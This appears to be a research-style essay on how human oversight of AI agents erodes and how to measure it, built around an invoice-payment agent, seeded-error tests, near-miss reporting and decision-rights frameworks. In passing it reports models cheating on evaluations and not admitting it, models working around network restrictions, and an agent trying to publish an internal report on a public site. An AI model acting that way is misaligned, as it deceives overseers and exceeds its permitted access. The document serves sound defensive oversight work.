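In the illustration below, an early invoice agent makes 1,000 payments a month and a more capable one makes 20,000. The newer agent's payments are one-tenth as likely to be harmful. Overseers catch half of the early agent's harmful payments and 13.6% of the newer agent's. The 13.6% comes from an Anthropic experiment, where it was the share of dangerous commands that paid testers caught while reviewing a coding agent, so it isn't an estimate for invoices.

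| | Early agent | Newer agent | Newer agent, better checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments a month | 1,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Share harmful | 2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Harmful payments | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Share caught | 50% | 13.6% | 75% |
| Harmful payments missed | 10 | about 35 | 10 |

Twenty times as many payments at a tenth of the error rate doubles the number of harmful payments, from 20 to 40. If the overseers still caught half, they would miss 20 instead of 10. At the lower catch rate of 13.6%, they miss about 35. If severity stays constant, the company has to catch 30 of the 40, or 75%, to keep missed harm where it was. If the catch rate stayed at 13.6%, the share of the agent's payments that are harmful would have to fall to about 0.06%.

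The newer agent still has a lower rate of missed errors, about 0.17% of payments compared with 1%. If the company would otherwise have made the extra 19,000 payments by hand, it should compare the agent's errors with those its staff would have made. The total number of missed errors matters more when the agent takes on work that nobody did before, or when a single bad payment could ruin the company.

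### What growing capability does to each quantity

The number of actions tends to rise as AI systems improve, because people use better systems to do more. Woods (2018), in *Resilience is a Verb*, describes a general pattern in which leaders use improvements to make systems do more, faster and in more complicated ways. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the number of publicly released tools for agents, of one common type, grew from about 5,000 to 177,000 in a year. The share of downloads going to tools that let an agent act, and not just read or analyse, rose from 24% to 65%. These figures don't count actions, but it would be surprising if agents were acting less.

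**The share that are harmful.** A more capable agent makes fewer honest mistakes, such as misreading a total, but it may not break fewer rules. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*, a 2026 report by Help Net Security, covers tests in which AISI ran five leading models 475 times each and looked for shortcuts that the task did not allow. All five cheated, and the stronger models were neither more nor less prone to it. AISI attributes the differences between models mainly to how developers had trained and aligned them. Cheating on a test isn't the same as harming a customer, but the result is a reason not to assume that this share will fall by itself.

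**The share not caught.** This share rises with falling vigilance, loss of skill and a higher volume of payments. Suppose the manager has time to check 1,000 payments a month and spots half of the harmful ones she checks. If there are 1,000 payments, she catches half of the harmful ones. If there are 20,000, she can check only 5%, so picking at random she catches 2.5% of the harmful ones on average. She can do much better by concentrating on risky payments, such as those to recently changed accounts, if the harmful ones are where she expects them.

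The average severity of an agent's failures can rise as its record improves, because companies give more important work to agents that have done well. In April 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far, but also more capable than any earlier one and used with more autonomy. It thought the model probably carried the greatest alignment-related risk as well. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic compared the model to a seasoned mountain guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice because they follow the seasoned guide up harder mountains.

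The formula can mislead if severity and detection are related. Suppose 36 of the 40 harmful payments are £200 duplicates and four are £18,000 frauds, so the average loss is £1,980. A check that catches every duplicate but no fraud has a catch rate of 90%. Four misses at the average loss would come to £7,920, but the company loses £72,000. The formula must therefore use the average severity of the payments that got through, which is harder to know than the average for those the overseers caught.

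### Four questions for any safeguard

The arithmetic and the two accounts of failure suggest four questions to ask about a safeguard:

1. What does it rely on?
2. Does that weaken as the AI becomes more capable?
3. Would anyone notice if it did?
4. What happens when the safeguard fails?

Rasmussen's *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* similarly calls for people to state the preconditions of safe operation explicitly and communicate them to those who run the plant. For the £10,000 approval rule, the preconditions include that large debts arrive as large payments, that the manager has time to read them, and that she can recognise a bad one. A more capable agent could weaken all of these by negotiating instalments, handling more invoices and writing more persuasive notes. The company might notice the instalments if someone counted payments just below the limit. It would probably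 not notice that the manager had become worse at recognising false invoices, because the ones she misses are paid like any others.

The answers can change when a company adds another safeguard. Ahmed and colleagues point out that fixing one risk may amplify another. For example, detailed explanations meant to make an AI system more transparent can overload people until they accept whatever it recommends. A company that adds longer notes to each payment should therefore check again whether the manager has time to read them.

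### Three awkward cases

A company might decide that no agent may pay a new supplier, and keep the rule for five years. The rule takes a whole class of payments away from the agent, so it doesn't depend on anyone being vigilant when an invoice arrives. Leaving it unchanged can still count as adapting in Woods's sense, which includes sticking to a plan while remaining able to recognise when it no longer fits.

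How well the rule lasts depends on how the company enforces it. An instruction in the agent's settings relies on the agent to comply, and in AISI's tests models worked around network restrictions meant to contain them. The rule depends much less on compliance if the payment system rejects any supplier missing from a list the agent can't edit, though the agent might still persuade the clerk to add one. The rule also doesn't cover changes to existing suppliers, so it would not have stopped the £18,400 payment to the printer's supposed new account. It can count as resilient for the danger it covers if someone regularly compares payments with an independent record of approved suppliers and reviews how new ones were added to the list.

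**A flexible rule that people only ever loosen.** Some organisations use flexibility well. Lanzolla and colleagues describe a company that ran 100 existing client files through each new lending model and compared the results with its relationship managers' judgements. It investigated disagreements before using the model and kept reviewing samples afterwards. The evidence could lead it to tighten the controls as easily as to relax them.

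The pressures Rasmussen described usually favour relaxing rules, because loosening a rule saves effort today, while the benefit of tightening it, an avoided accident, is hard to see. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version of its coding agent had created standing permissions for the agent to run certain commands without asking. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks, and many of the permissions were broad enough to allow almost any command. Loosening may be justified if the agent has improved. If nobody can name a result that would lead them to tighten the rule again, though, the rule is flexible but not resilient. Permissions that expire after three months would help, because someone would have to justify renewing them.

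**A check that fails by stopping all work.** Suppose the payment system confirms each account number with the bank, and holds every payment when the bank's service is down. No false invoice gets through and everyone notices the failure at once, so the check is resilient by the definition above. But suppliers go unpaid and complain, and after the third stoppage someone finds a way to switch the check off. Anthropic reports that a quarter of interactive sessions with its coding agent started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether. Some of those users may have been working where the agent could do little damage, but one customer, the payroll company Gusto, told Anthropic that tiresome prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks.

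*Aligning Different Schools of Thought on Resilience* (2018) contrasts fail-safe design, which tries to prevent failure, with safe-fail design, which tries to make failure tolerable. For the finance team, a safe-fail check might hold payments to new or changed accounts but let through small payments to long-established ones. This allows some risk, but people are more likely to leave the check switched on. In some work, a complete stop is itself dangerous. For example, an insulin pump that shuts down whenever its monitor fails can harm the patient.

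### Can anyone show that a safeguard will last?

Woods argues that every system has boundaries and that people are usually overconfident about where those boundaries are. If so, no test on today's agents can establish that a safeguard will work on all future ones. This partly supports the objection that this analysis is irrelevant because nobody can test a safeguard against abilities that no AI yet has.

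A conditional claim about a safeguard can still be useful, because the company knows which new abilities should worry it and doesn't have to start again with every update. For example, an agent can't pay a new supplier directly as long as the payment system rejects every account that isn't on the approved list and the agent can't change the list or the system. This safeguard still works if the agent gets better at reading contracts or writing convincing emails, but it may fail if the agent becomes able to break into the payment system.

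If the company handles 20,000 payments a month, 0.2% of them are harmful, and it catches 75% of those, it misses 10 a month. If the number of payments doubles and the harmful share stays the same, the company has to catch 87.5% to keep missing only 10. It can track the number of payments itself and act on a rise before more false invoices get through.

Such a claim is only as good as its list of conditions, which may be incomplete. The claim about new suppliers, for example, covers only direct payments, so it would falsely reassure a company whose clerk adds any supplier the agent requests. Some conditions are impossible to check in practice. "This works as long as the agent isn't hiding anything" gives an overseer nothing to measure. Other conditions can stop holding without anyone noticing. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* raises this danger about the properties of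 today's models that oversight relies on, and *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found many of those properties weakening. A company that relies on a conditional claim therefore has to name someone to check each condition, and decide in advance what the agent must stop doing if one no longer holds.

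## Tests and warning signs that show where oversight is weakening

A company can count the false invoices it has paid, but only after the money has gone. When fraud is rare, a quarter without a loss is also weak evidence that oversight works. Suppose fraudsters send the finance team one false invoice a quarter. A manager who catches 80% of them avoids a loss in four quarters out of five on average, and a manager who catches only 40% still does so in two out of five.

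A leading indicator is a measurement that changes before harm occurs. Aviation uses leading indicators alongside accident records. NASA (2016), for example, presents its reports of "precursors" as a complement to the records of the US aviation regulator and accident investigators.

One simple early sign of weakening oversight is that problems wait longer for a person to deal with them. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose adding up the delays from an agent's action to a warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to a remedy. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody stopped the run for another two and a half hours. A lengthening delay is a sign that reviewers are running out of capacity, but it doesn't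 measure how well they review the cases they reach.

### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

Most companies could calculate an override rate, the share of an agent's proposals that people reject or change, from their logs. Suppose that in January the finance agent makes 25 errors in 1,000 invoices and the manager stops 20 of them. In June she stops five in another 1,000 invoices. If an update has cut the agent's errors to six, she still catches nearly all of them. If the agent still makes 25, then 20 bad payments go out. The override rate drops from 2% to 0.5% either way, because it doesn't count the errors she missed.

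Anthropic's figures for its coding agent have the same problem. Users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and the company suspects that many approve by reflex. But most of the requests are probably for safe commands, so a careful user might approve nearly as many. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't approve everything, but they may reject a plan only because they wanted something different. Interpreting either figure requires knowing how many of the requests or plans deserved rejection. A seeded-error test solves this by planting a known number of errors in the work a person reviews and counting how many she catches.

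### One dangerous command in each of 1,053 sessions

Anthropic published the largest such test of people supervising an AI agent in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request did no damage.

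The testers caught the dangerous command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6%. The agent's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers approved and missed only six that they caught.

The check missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those, about 5%, so 110 got past both. The testers would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of the check's. The commands the check missed therefore seem to have been harder for people too, which is a problem for a company that expects a person to catch whatever its automated check lets through.

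Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The automated check did as well late in a session as it did early. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late rates come from different people. The drop may reflect falling vigilance, or the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

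The study also took place outside the testers' own work. With no project to lose, they may have read less carefully than programmers protecting their own files. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The true rate for programmers at work could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%. This weakness is common in the field. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that empirical studies of oversight have mostly used artificial checking tasks.

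Anthropic's announcement doesn't report how often the testers or the check flagged safe commands. This matters because a program that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053. Anthropic also used the result to argue for making the check its default. Even with these limits, 13.6% is too low to safely assume that people who approve a long series of requests are reading them.

### How to run a seeded-error test

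Airports have tested their staff in this way for years. At many of them, a threat image projection system inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns or knives into the images of passengers' bags. Screeners get regular feedback on how many they spot. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports an average catch rate of 88% at one European airport. Unlike Anthropic's testers, these screeners had trained for the task and got feedback on it.

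US regulators require similar tests of airport screeners and of clinical laboratories, which must process samples without seeing the known results. Pistillo and colleagues found no published test of this kind for the people at the leading AI companies who review what AI monitors flag.

Someone outside the finance team should choose the errors used to test it. Past mistakes are a good source, as are the problems the company fears most, such as a changed account number, a bill split to stay under the approval limit, or a note citing a contract clause that doesn't exist.

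The choice of which errors to plant has a large effect on the score. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced code with a hidden defect. The code passed the checks that participants could run, so they could find the defect only by reading the code, thinking about the requirements or writing their own tests. They found and fixed 28 of 71 defects, but the rate ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. A company that plants easy errors in spring and hard ones in autumn will see its score fall even if its reviewers are no worse at finding errors. It should vary the individual errors but keep the mix of types and difficulty the same.

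A company can plant only the errors it can think of, and a more capable agent may make others. It should therefore also check a random sample of approved payments thoroughly against contracts and suppliers' own records. If the real errors in that sample look nothing like the planted ones, the test is out of date.

The planted invoices must reach the manager in the usual queue, and the payment system must block payment of any she approves. The company should insert each error after the agent has finished its work, because otherwise the agent may correct it before the manager sees it.

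Hiding the errors well is difficult. In a study by Riz à Porta and colleagues, 51 screeners rated 600 projected images and judged about a third unrealistic, for instance because a gun lay on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. The problem affected 65% of images in which the threat appeared among loose items in a tray, but 8% of those in which it appeared inside a bag. Screeners may learn to look for such flaws instead of weapons, and a manager could learn that the test invoices always come from suppliers she has never heard of.

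The number of errors to plant depends on how small a change the company wants to detect. If the catch rate is *p*₁ in one period and *p*₂ in the next, each period needs roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

planted errors. The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of finding a change when there is none (5% significance), and the 0.84 sets an 80% chance of finding a real one (80% power). For a fall from 80% to 60%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 errors per period. A fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290.

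A manager who reviews 400 invoices a day sees about 24,000 in a quarter, so 80 planted errors would be one invoice in 300. A lawyer who reviews 30 contracts a month sees only 90 in a quarter, so almost all of them would need a planted error to reach 80. Small teams can pool several reviewers' results or compare whole years, but pooling doesn't show how each person is doing, and comparing years delays the findings.

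Planting errors also changes the performance it measures. If 0.2% of the 24,000 invoices are harmful, the manager sees 48 of them in a quarter, and the planted errors raise this to 128. People are worse at spotting things that rarely appear, and airports use projected threats partly to keep screeners alert. The test may therefore make the manager more vigilant, but her score will overstate how well she would do without it. This overstatement will probably grow as the agent improves and real errors become rarer.

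*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares checklists with tests of what overseers catch. With a checklist, an auditor can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have heard about automation bias, but neither is evidence that anyone would notice a false invoice. Tests provide that evidence, but they cost more and require expertise, and it is unclear whether a company should repeat them after every update or change of staff.

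### Less able, or more reluctant to object

Suppose the manager's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. Before retraining her, the company should check how often she stops payments that were fine. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes analysing overseers with signal detection theory, and Gaube and colleagues adopt the same view of monitoring.

In this theory, every invoice gives the manager some impression that something is wrong. False invoices give a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap, so she has to set a threshold above which she objects. Her hit rate is the share of false invoices she stops, and her false-alarm rate is the share of good ones she stops. If she lowers the threshold, both rates rise. Her sensitivity, written *d′*, measures how well she tells the two kinds apart wherever she sets the threshold:

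*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The function *z* converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. In January she stops 80% of the false invoices and 10% of the good ones, which gives 0.84 − (−1.28), or about 2.1. In June she stops 60% and 2%, which gives 0.25 − (−2.05), or about 2.3. By this measure she is no less able to recognise a false invoice, but she has become more reluctant to object. Out of 400 good invoices, she stops 40 in January and eight in June. Perhaps suppliers complained about the delays. In that case a course in spotting fraud would help little, and the company should make it easier for her to object.

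The formula assumes that impressions of false invoices vary as much as impressions of good ones. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, found that this assumption fails for airport screeners. When they told 31 screeners to flag bags more readily, *d′* fell, though the instruction shouldn't have changed the screeners' ability to detect threats. An alternative measure, which allows impressions of threats to vary more than impressions of harmless bags, stayed constant.

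The choice of measure affects the verdict on the manager. If her ability had stayed the same, cutting her false alarms from 10% to 2% would have lowered her hit rate to 53% according to *d′*, but only to about 65% according to the measure that fitted the screeners. Her actual hit rate was 60%. On either measure, most of the fall is explained by her being more reluctant to flag invoices, but on the screeners' measure she has also lost a little ability. It is not known which measure suits invoices.

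Low sensitivity doesn't prove a loss of skill either. If the manager approves half of her invoices unread and reviews the rest as she did in January, her hits fall to 40% and her false alarms to 5%. Her *d′* drops to about 1.4, although she is as skilled as before.

### Testing people without the AI

A company can distinguish lost skill from falling vigilance by giving the manager an announced test on invoices without the agent's notes. This works only if the false invoices in the test match the errors that the company plants in her normal work. If she catches 85% in the test but 45% in her normal work, her vigilance has probably fallen. If she catches only 50% in the test, she probably needs training. The company should also run the test before it introduces the agent, because without a starting score it can't tell whether she has lost the skill or never had it.

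The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues gives some reason to think such a test measures the right thing. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. But the experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, skill levels were self-rated, and everyone had the agent's help. The study supports testing people's skill at the task itself, but it doesn't show how much a score earned without AI predicts.

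Asking people how confident they are doesn't reliably show whether they are catching defects. In 79% of the cases where participants missed a hidden defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. A better interface may not correct this overconfidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface that set out an agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate.

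Activity records can also mislead. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent a larger share of the task without typing when they fixed the defect (62%) than when they missed it (43%), presumably because they were reading or thinking. An employer who treated not typing as a sign of inattention would often have flagged the wrong people.

### Comparing what people and the agent expect

A manager might catch every planted error and still be unable to predict what the agent will do next week. A company can try to measure this aspect of oversight, called projection congruence, by having the manager and the agent forecast the same cases separately. Lou and colleagues argue for comparing the whole range of outcomes each side expects, rather than a single predicted step, and the weight each gives to competing goals. They also argue for repeating the comparison over time, and suggest overlap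 between the forecasts as a possible measure.

For the printer's invoice with the new account number, the forecasts might look like this:

| Agent's next step | Manager's forecast | Agent's forecast | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the payment until someone telephones | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Email the address on the invoice | 15% | 60% | 15% |
| Pay at once | 5% | 20% | 5% |

Adding up the last column gives an overlap of 40%. Identical forecasts would score 100%. Both sides would expect payment on an ordinary invoice, so the overlap would be close to 100%. The company therefore has to choose cases in which its goals conflict, such as an invoice with a suspicious account and a discount that expires today.

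The manager should write down her forecast before she sees the agent's, or she may simply adopt it. The company then has to compare the agent's forecast with what the agent does. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI found that models didn't consistently admit their attempts to cheat on its tests when asked, and that they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. An agent's forecasts of its own actions may be just as unreliable.

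A cruder measure avoids the problem by counting how often the manager correctly predicts the agent's next action. This requires only her forecasts and the log. With either measure, the company should also compare her forecasts with its written fraud policy, in case her priorities have drifted towards the agent's.

### Reports of near misses

Planted errors and forecasts cover only the problems that somebody thought to test. Staff notice others, for example when a clerk stops a payment that the agent should never have proposed. Aviation has a well-developed way of collecting reports of such near misses. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, describes its Aviation Safety Reporting System as voluntary, confidential and non-punitive. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others can report anything they believe made flying less safe. The FAA pays for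 the system, but NASA runs it, so people don't report to the body that could punish them.

Reporting also brings limited immunity. The conditions in NASA (2021) include sending the report within ten days of the violation, or of when the person should have known about it, and having had no violation in the previous five years. But immunity isn't the only motive, since about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots.

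A company could copy the main features on a small scale. The clerk would report to someone outside the finance team, who would remove her name before passing the report on, and the company would promise not to punish an honest mistake reported within ten days. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws a similar lesson for AI from aviation, and warns that operators tend to suppress reports unless separate organisations operate, regulate and investigate. That separation is harder within one company, where the person who receives the reports and the person who bought the agent may have the same boss.

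*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends treating near misses as data about the health of the whole deployment and using them to update tests, rules and guidance. For example, near misses in the finance team could be reused as planted errors the following quarter.

The number of reports is a poor indicator on its own. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* gives an average of about 400 reports a month early on and 8,841 a month in 2023. People may have become more willing to report, and far more of them may have known how, so the 22-fold increase doesn't mean that flying became 22 times as dangerous. A company should likewise expect reports to rise after it promises not to punish anyone, and it should worry if they stop while the agent is taking on more work.

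### Matching the test to the problem

Each test detects some of the five processes of erosion and misses others:

| Test | Can reveal | Cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | That something has changed | Which of the five processes changed it, or whether the AI simply improved |
| Planted errors, with false alarms counted | That people catch fewer errors or have become reluctant to object | Whether falling vigilance or loss of skill is the cause; authority drift; oversight decoupling; a change in the AI |
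| Announced test without the AI | Loss of skill, and falling vigilance if people do much better than on planted errors | Authority drift; oversight decoupling; a change in the AI |
| Separate forecasts | Oversight decoupling, and a change in the AI if its actions suddenly stop matching people's forecasts | Falling vigilance; loss of skill; authority drift that people have come to expect |
| Near-miss reports | Authority drift or a change in the AI, if someone notices it | Anything that nobody notices, which often includes oversight decoupling and falling vigilance |

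Authority drift is the easiest to miss. Planted errors test only the decisions that still reach the manager, so her score can stay at 80% while the agent settles more and more disputes without her. If she predicts a score of 80%, her forecasts will be accurate too. The most direct test is to compare the agent's log with the written rules on who decides what. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to disclose every case in which an agent made a decision that the company had reserved for people.

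### When people know about the test

People and AI models both behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Pistillo and colleagues accept this and expect seeded-error tests to overstate how much reviewers catch in real work.

For people, this affects the level of the score more than its trend. If the manager tries a little harder every quarter because she knows about the planted invoices, a fall from 80% to 60% still suggests that her checking has weakened. The airport evidence supports using scores for comparison. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect projected threats to be easier to spot than real ones, but cite earlier research in which screeners who spotted more projected threats also did better on a separate certification test.

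The same defence is weaker for AI agents, because models are getting better at recognising tests. If an agent's forecasts match its actions more closely after an update, it may have become more predictable, or it may have learned to spot the company's test cases. The company should therefore take forecasts on randomly chosen live cases and compare them with the ordinary log.

Another objection is that an indicator stops being informative once people's jobs depend on it. A manager who needs a high catch rate can hold every invoice, which catches every planted error but leaves suppliers unpaid. Counting false alarms exposes this, but it doesn't expose a manager who has learned what planted invoices look like, or a department head who keeps the planted errors easy to spot. If the department's bonus depends on few near misses, the clerks will stop reporting them.

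A bad score should restrict the agent's permissions rather than threaten the manager's job. For example, the company could decide in advance that if the team catches fewer than 60% of planted errors in a quarter, the agent may not pay into changed accounts until the rate recovers. The manager would still have some reason to game the test, because she would have to handle those payments herself, but her job wouldn't depend on the result. Removing all consequences would leave her no reason to game it, but then nobody would have to act on a bad score.

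## Dividing authority between people and AI agents

A company can restrict the finance agent's authority after a poor test score only if it has already defined that authority. A decision right is the authority to make a particular kind of decision for an organisation. Several parties can hold rights over the same decision. The agent may have the right to propose a large payment, the manager to approve it, and the clerk to stop it before the bank sends the money.

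Decision rights differ from technical access. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes an agent's action-space, the actions its tools and permissions allow, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to pursue a goal. An agent that can log in to the payment system can pay anybody, even if the written rules leave disputed invoices to the manager. Authority drift happens when the agent starts settling those disputes itself. No alarm goes off because its access has not changed.

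### Four ways to limit an agent

Suppose the printer has overcharged the company by £1,200, and the manager asks the agent to get the money back.

She could approve each action. The agent would ask before it searches old invoices, emails the printer or answers the printer's reply, perhaps 30 times in all, and she could refuse any step. But she would see the steps one at a time, and a series of harmless-looking emails can add up to a deal she never wanted, in which the company gets its refund by committing to another year's orders.

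She could approve a plan instead. The agent describes what it intends to do, and she accepts, edits or rejects the plan while it is still easy to change. A plan shows where the work is heading, which is hard to see from single steps, but the agent has to write it before knowing how the printer will respond. Anthropic describes a case among its own staff in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check stopped it. Someone who had approved a plan to upload the report would have had no reason to expect that.

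With checkpoints at set events, the agent works alone until it is about to take a listed action, such as accepting an offer, and then waits for permission. The manager answers one or two questions instead of 30, but the checkpoints work only if the list includes the right actions.

Finally, she could prohibit the agent from agreeing to contracts at all. This takes none of her attention while the agent works, but it also rules out good contracts, which a person then has to negotiate. People can still get around some prohibitions. For example, the automated check on Anthropic's coding agent has a category of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets outside the organisation. Users who want to take such an action have to run it themselves or switch to another mode.

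### Where human attention does most good

Anthropic's usage data shows that users of its coding agent approved 97% of action requests but rejected 39% of plans, though the two figures are only roughly comparable. About half of active command-line users had also written standing permissions that let the agent run shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer, without asking. About 5% allowed every such command, and another 43% allowed the agent to run a programming language such as Python, which in practice lets it do much the same things. At some point, 62% of users had either bypassed the prompts or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands.

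The gap has several possible explanations, so it doesn't by itself show that people should be asked about plans instead of actions. Someone who asks for a plan has probably already decided to think about it. A user who has corrected the plan also has less reason to refuse the steps that follow, so a low rejection rate for actions may partly reflect good corrections to the plans. Standing permissions remove requests that users consider routine, which should leave a riskier mix and make the 97% less reassuring.

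Plans also take longer to read. If a plan takes two minutes and an action request five seconds, rejection rates of 39% and 3% mean that a reviewer rejects a plan about every five minutes or an action request about every three. But if reading an action request properly takes 20 seconds, reviewing plans produces more rejections per minute. Anthropic doesn't report reading times, and a rejection isn't necessarily a caught error, so we can't tell from these percentages which kind of review is the better use of people's attention.

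A better reason to favour plans is that the manager knows whether a plan is what she wants, and no check can determine that without her. Whether a command is safe is a technical question, which an automated check assessed far better than the testers did in Anthropic's seeded-error test. People should therefore give most of their attention to aims, trade-offs and the few actions that nobody can undo. Experienced users of the coding agent already approve fewer single steps, but they decide which ones to skip, and an employer may want to make that choice.

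### Authority that runs out

Lou and colleagues argue that agents need staged control, because delegating a long task is no longer a one-time transfer of authority. They propose requiring a person to reauthorise the agent before it goes beyond the original task, commits resources irreversibly, or delegates part of the work to an outside tool or system.

All three can come up in the dispute over the £1,200. The printer offers a £1,500 credit if the company signs a twelve-month contract, but signing a contract goes beyond recovering an overcharge. Then it offers £1,000 on condition that the company drops all other claims, and accepting would be hard to undo. When talks stall, the agent proposes handing the case to a debt-collection service that runs its own AI agent. The manager has to decide again at each point, although she approved the task at the start.

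Lou and colleagues describe authority that people can pause or reclaim at such points. A company can go further and have the authority lapse unless the manager renews it. When she is busy, an agent whose authority she has to reclaim carries on until she acts. If the authority lapses, the agent stops, so her inattention causes a delay instead of an unwanted contract.

Some systems already give agents authority that can lapse. Tencent's coding agent, one of IMDA's case studies, needs permission to edit files, and the permission lasts for one session. Permission to run shell commands can be permanent for a project or command, but the agent has to ask again if a variant looks suspicious. At Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, the human resources director issues the payroll agent a new digital credential before each monthly run. The credential specifies which employees' records the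 agent may use and the most it may transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside those limits. Authority can also lapse because of how the agent behaves. If the automated check on Anthropic's coding agent blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress, the user has to approve actions by hand again.

Lou and colleagues have proposed staged control but not tested it, and its three triggers are not equally reliable. A payment system can detect a payment, and an access system can detect a request to bring in another agent, but deciding whether the agent has gone beyond its task takes judgement. If the agent makes that judgement itself, the control depends on the agent it is meant to restrain. The company can reduce this dependence by writing the task narrowly, for example "recover up to £1,200 as a refund or credit, with no new commitments", and having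 someone else check the agent's emails against it.

Renewals can also recreate the problem of reflexive approval, since a manager who renews the agent's authority 40 times a day will soon stop thinking about each renewal.

### Singapore's guidance

Singapore launched IMDA's framework in January 2026 and revised it in May. The January version already called for human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and for regular audits of whether that approval still works. IMDA's examples also include unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice the median length, and limits that users set, such as a maximum purchase.

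IMDA also advises that approval requests be short and make the risk clear. The approver should be able to edit a complex plan, and the organisation can require a written reason before anyone approves or rejects a high-risk action. If the approver is unreachable, or the agent tries something that no approval policy covers, the default should be refusal. An agent's authority should be narrow, limited to a period or session, and not transferable to another agent.

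One of the framework's case studies shows how a company might apply such rules. Dayos, which automates business software, scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests alone, such as password resets, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the remedy. The agent takes no part in the last 10%, which include security changes. This is Dayos's own account. The company reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees, but that figure doesn't measure how many mistakes got through.

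The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, has worked with banks and technology companies on a more automatic version, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), released in July 2026. According to Fintech News Singapore, SAFR sits between an agent and the systems it acts on. It checks the agent's identity and authority, the institution's controls and the level of risk. It then allows the action, allows it but flags it for later monitoring, sends it to a person, or rejects it. SAFR records each decision in a log that reveals tampering.

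An institution can have the agent itself produce a record before each action, or install a gateway that intercepts the agent's requests to other systems. The gateway looks more resilient because it doesn't rely on the agent to declare what it is doing. With either method, SAFR only applies the limits that the institution has chosen, even if those limits are bad. It also has no regulatory force. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that it is neither guidance nor a statement of what supervisors expect. MAS issued supervisory guidelines on AI risk in October 2026, which take effect in phases from October 2027, but it will consult further on agents in 2027, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*.

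In November, MAS announced work on a "Know Your Agent" protocol that could let a bank check whose agent it is dealing with and what that agent may do. The Business Times' *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* reports that MAS will also set up a trial in which agents manage companies' cash. The company sets the agent's mandate, while the bank sets the controls and decides the terms on which it accepts each instruction. This division could make limits more durable, because a finance department under pressure can quickly loosen its own rules but not the bank's. The head of MAS, Chia Der Jiun, also advised people against giving personal agents the login details for their accounts, as some already do. An agent that logs in as its owner has all of the owner's access, and the bank may be unable to tell which of them acted.

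### Rules for the invoice team

The finance team's company could sort the agent's actions by whether anyone can undo them, how much money is at stake and how unfamiliar the situation is. Unfamiliarity matters because a good record on familiar cases is weak evidence of how the agent will handle a new kind of case.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Value | Novelty | Who decides | What ends the authority |
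|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match an invoice to its order and delivery record | Yes | None directly | Low | Agent | A monthly audit finds more than 1% wrong |
| Pay a matched invoice into a long-established account | Rarely | Up to £10,000 per supplier per month | Low | Agent | The supplier's total reaches £10,000, or its details change |
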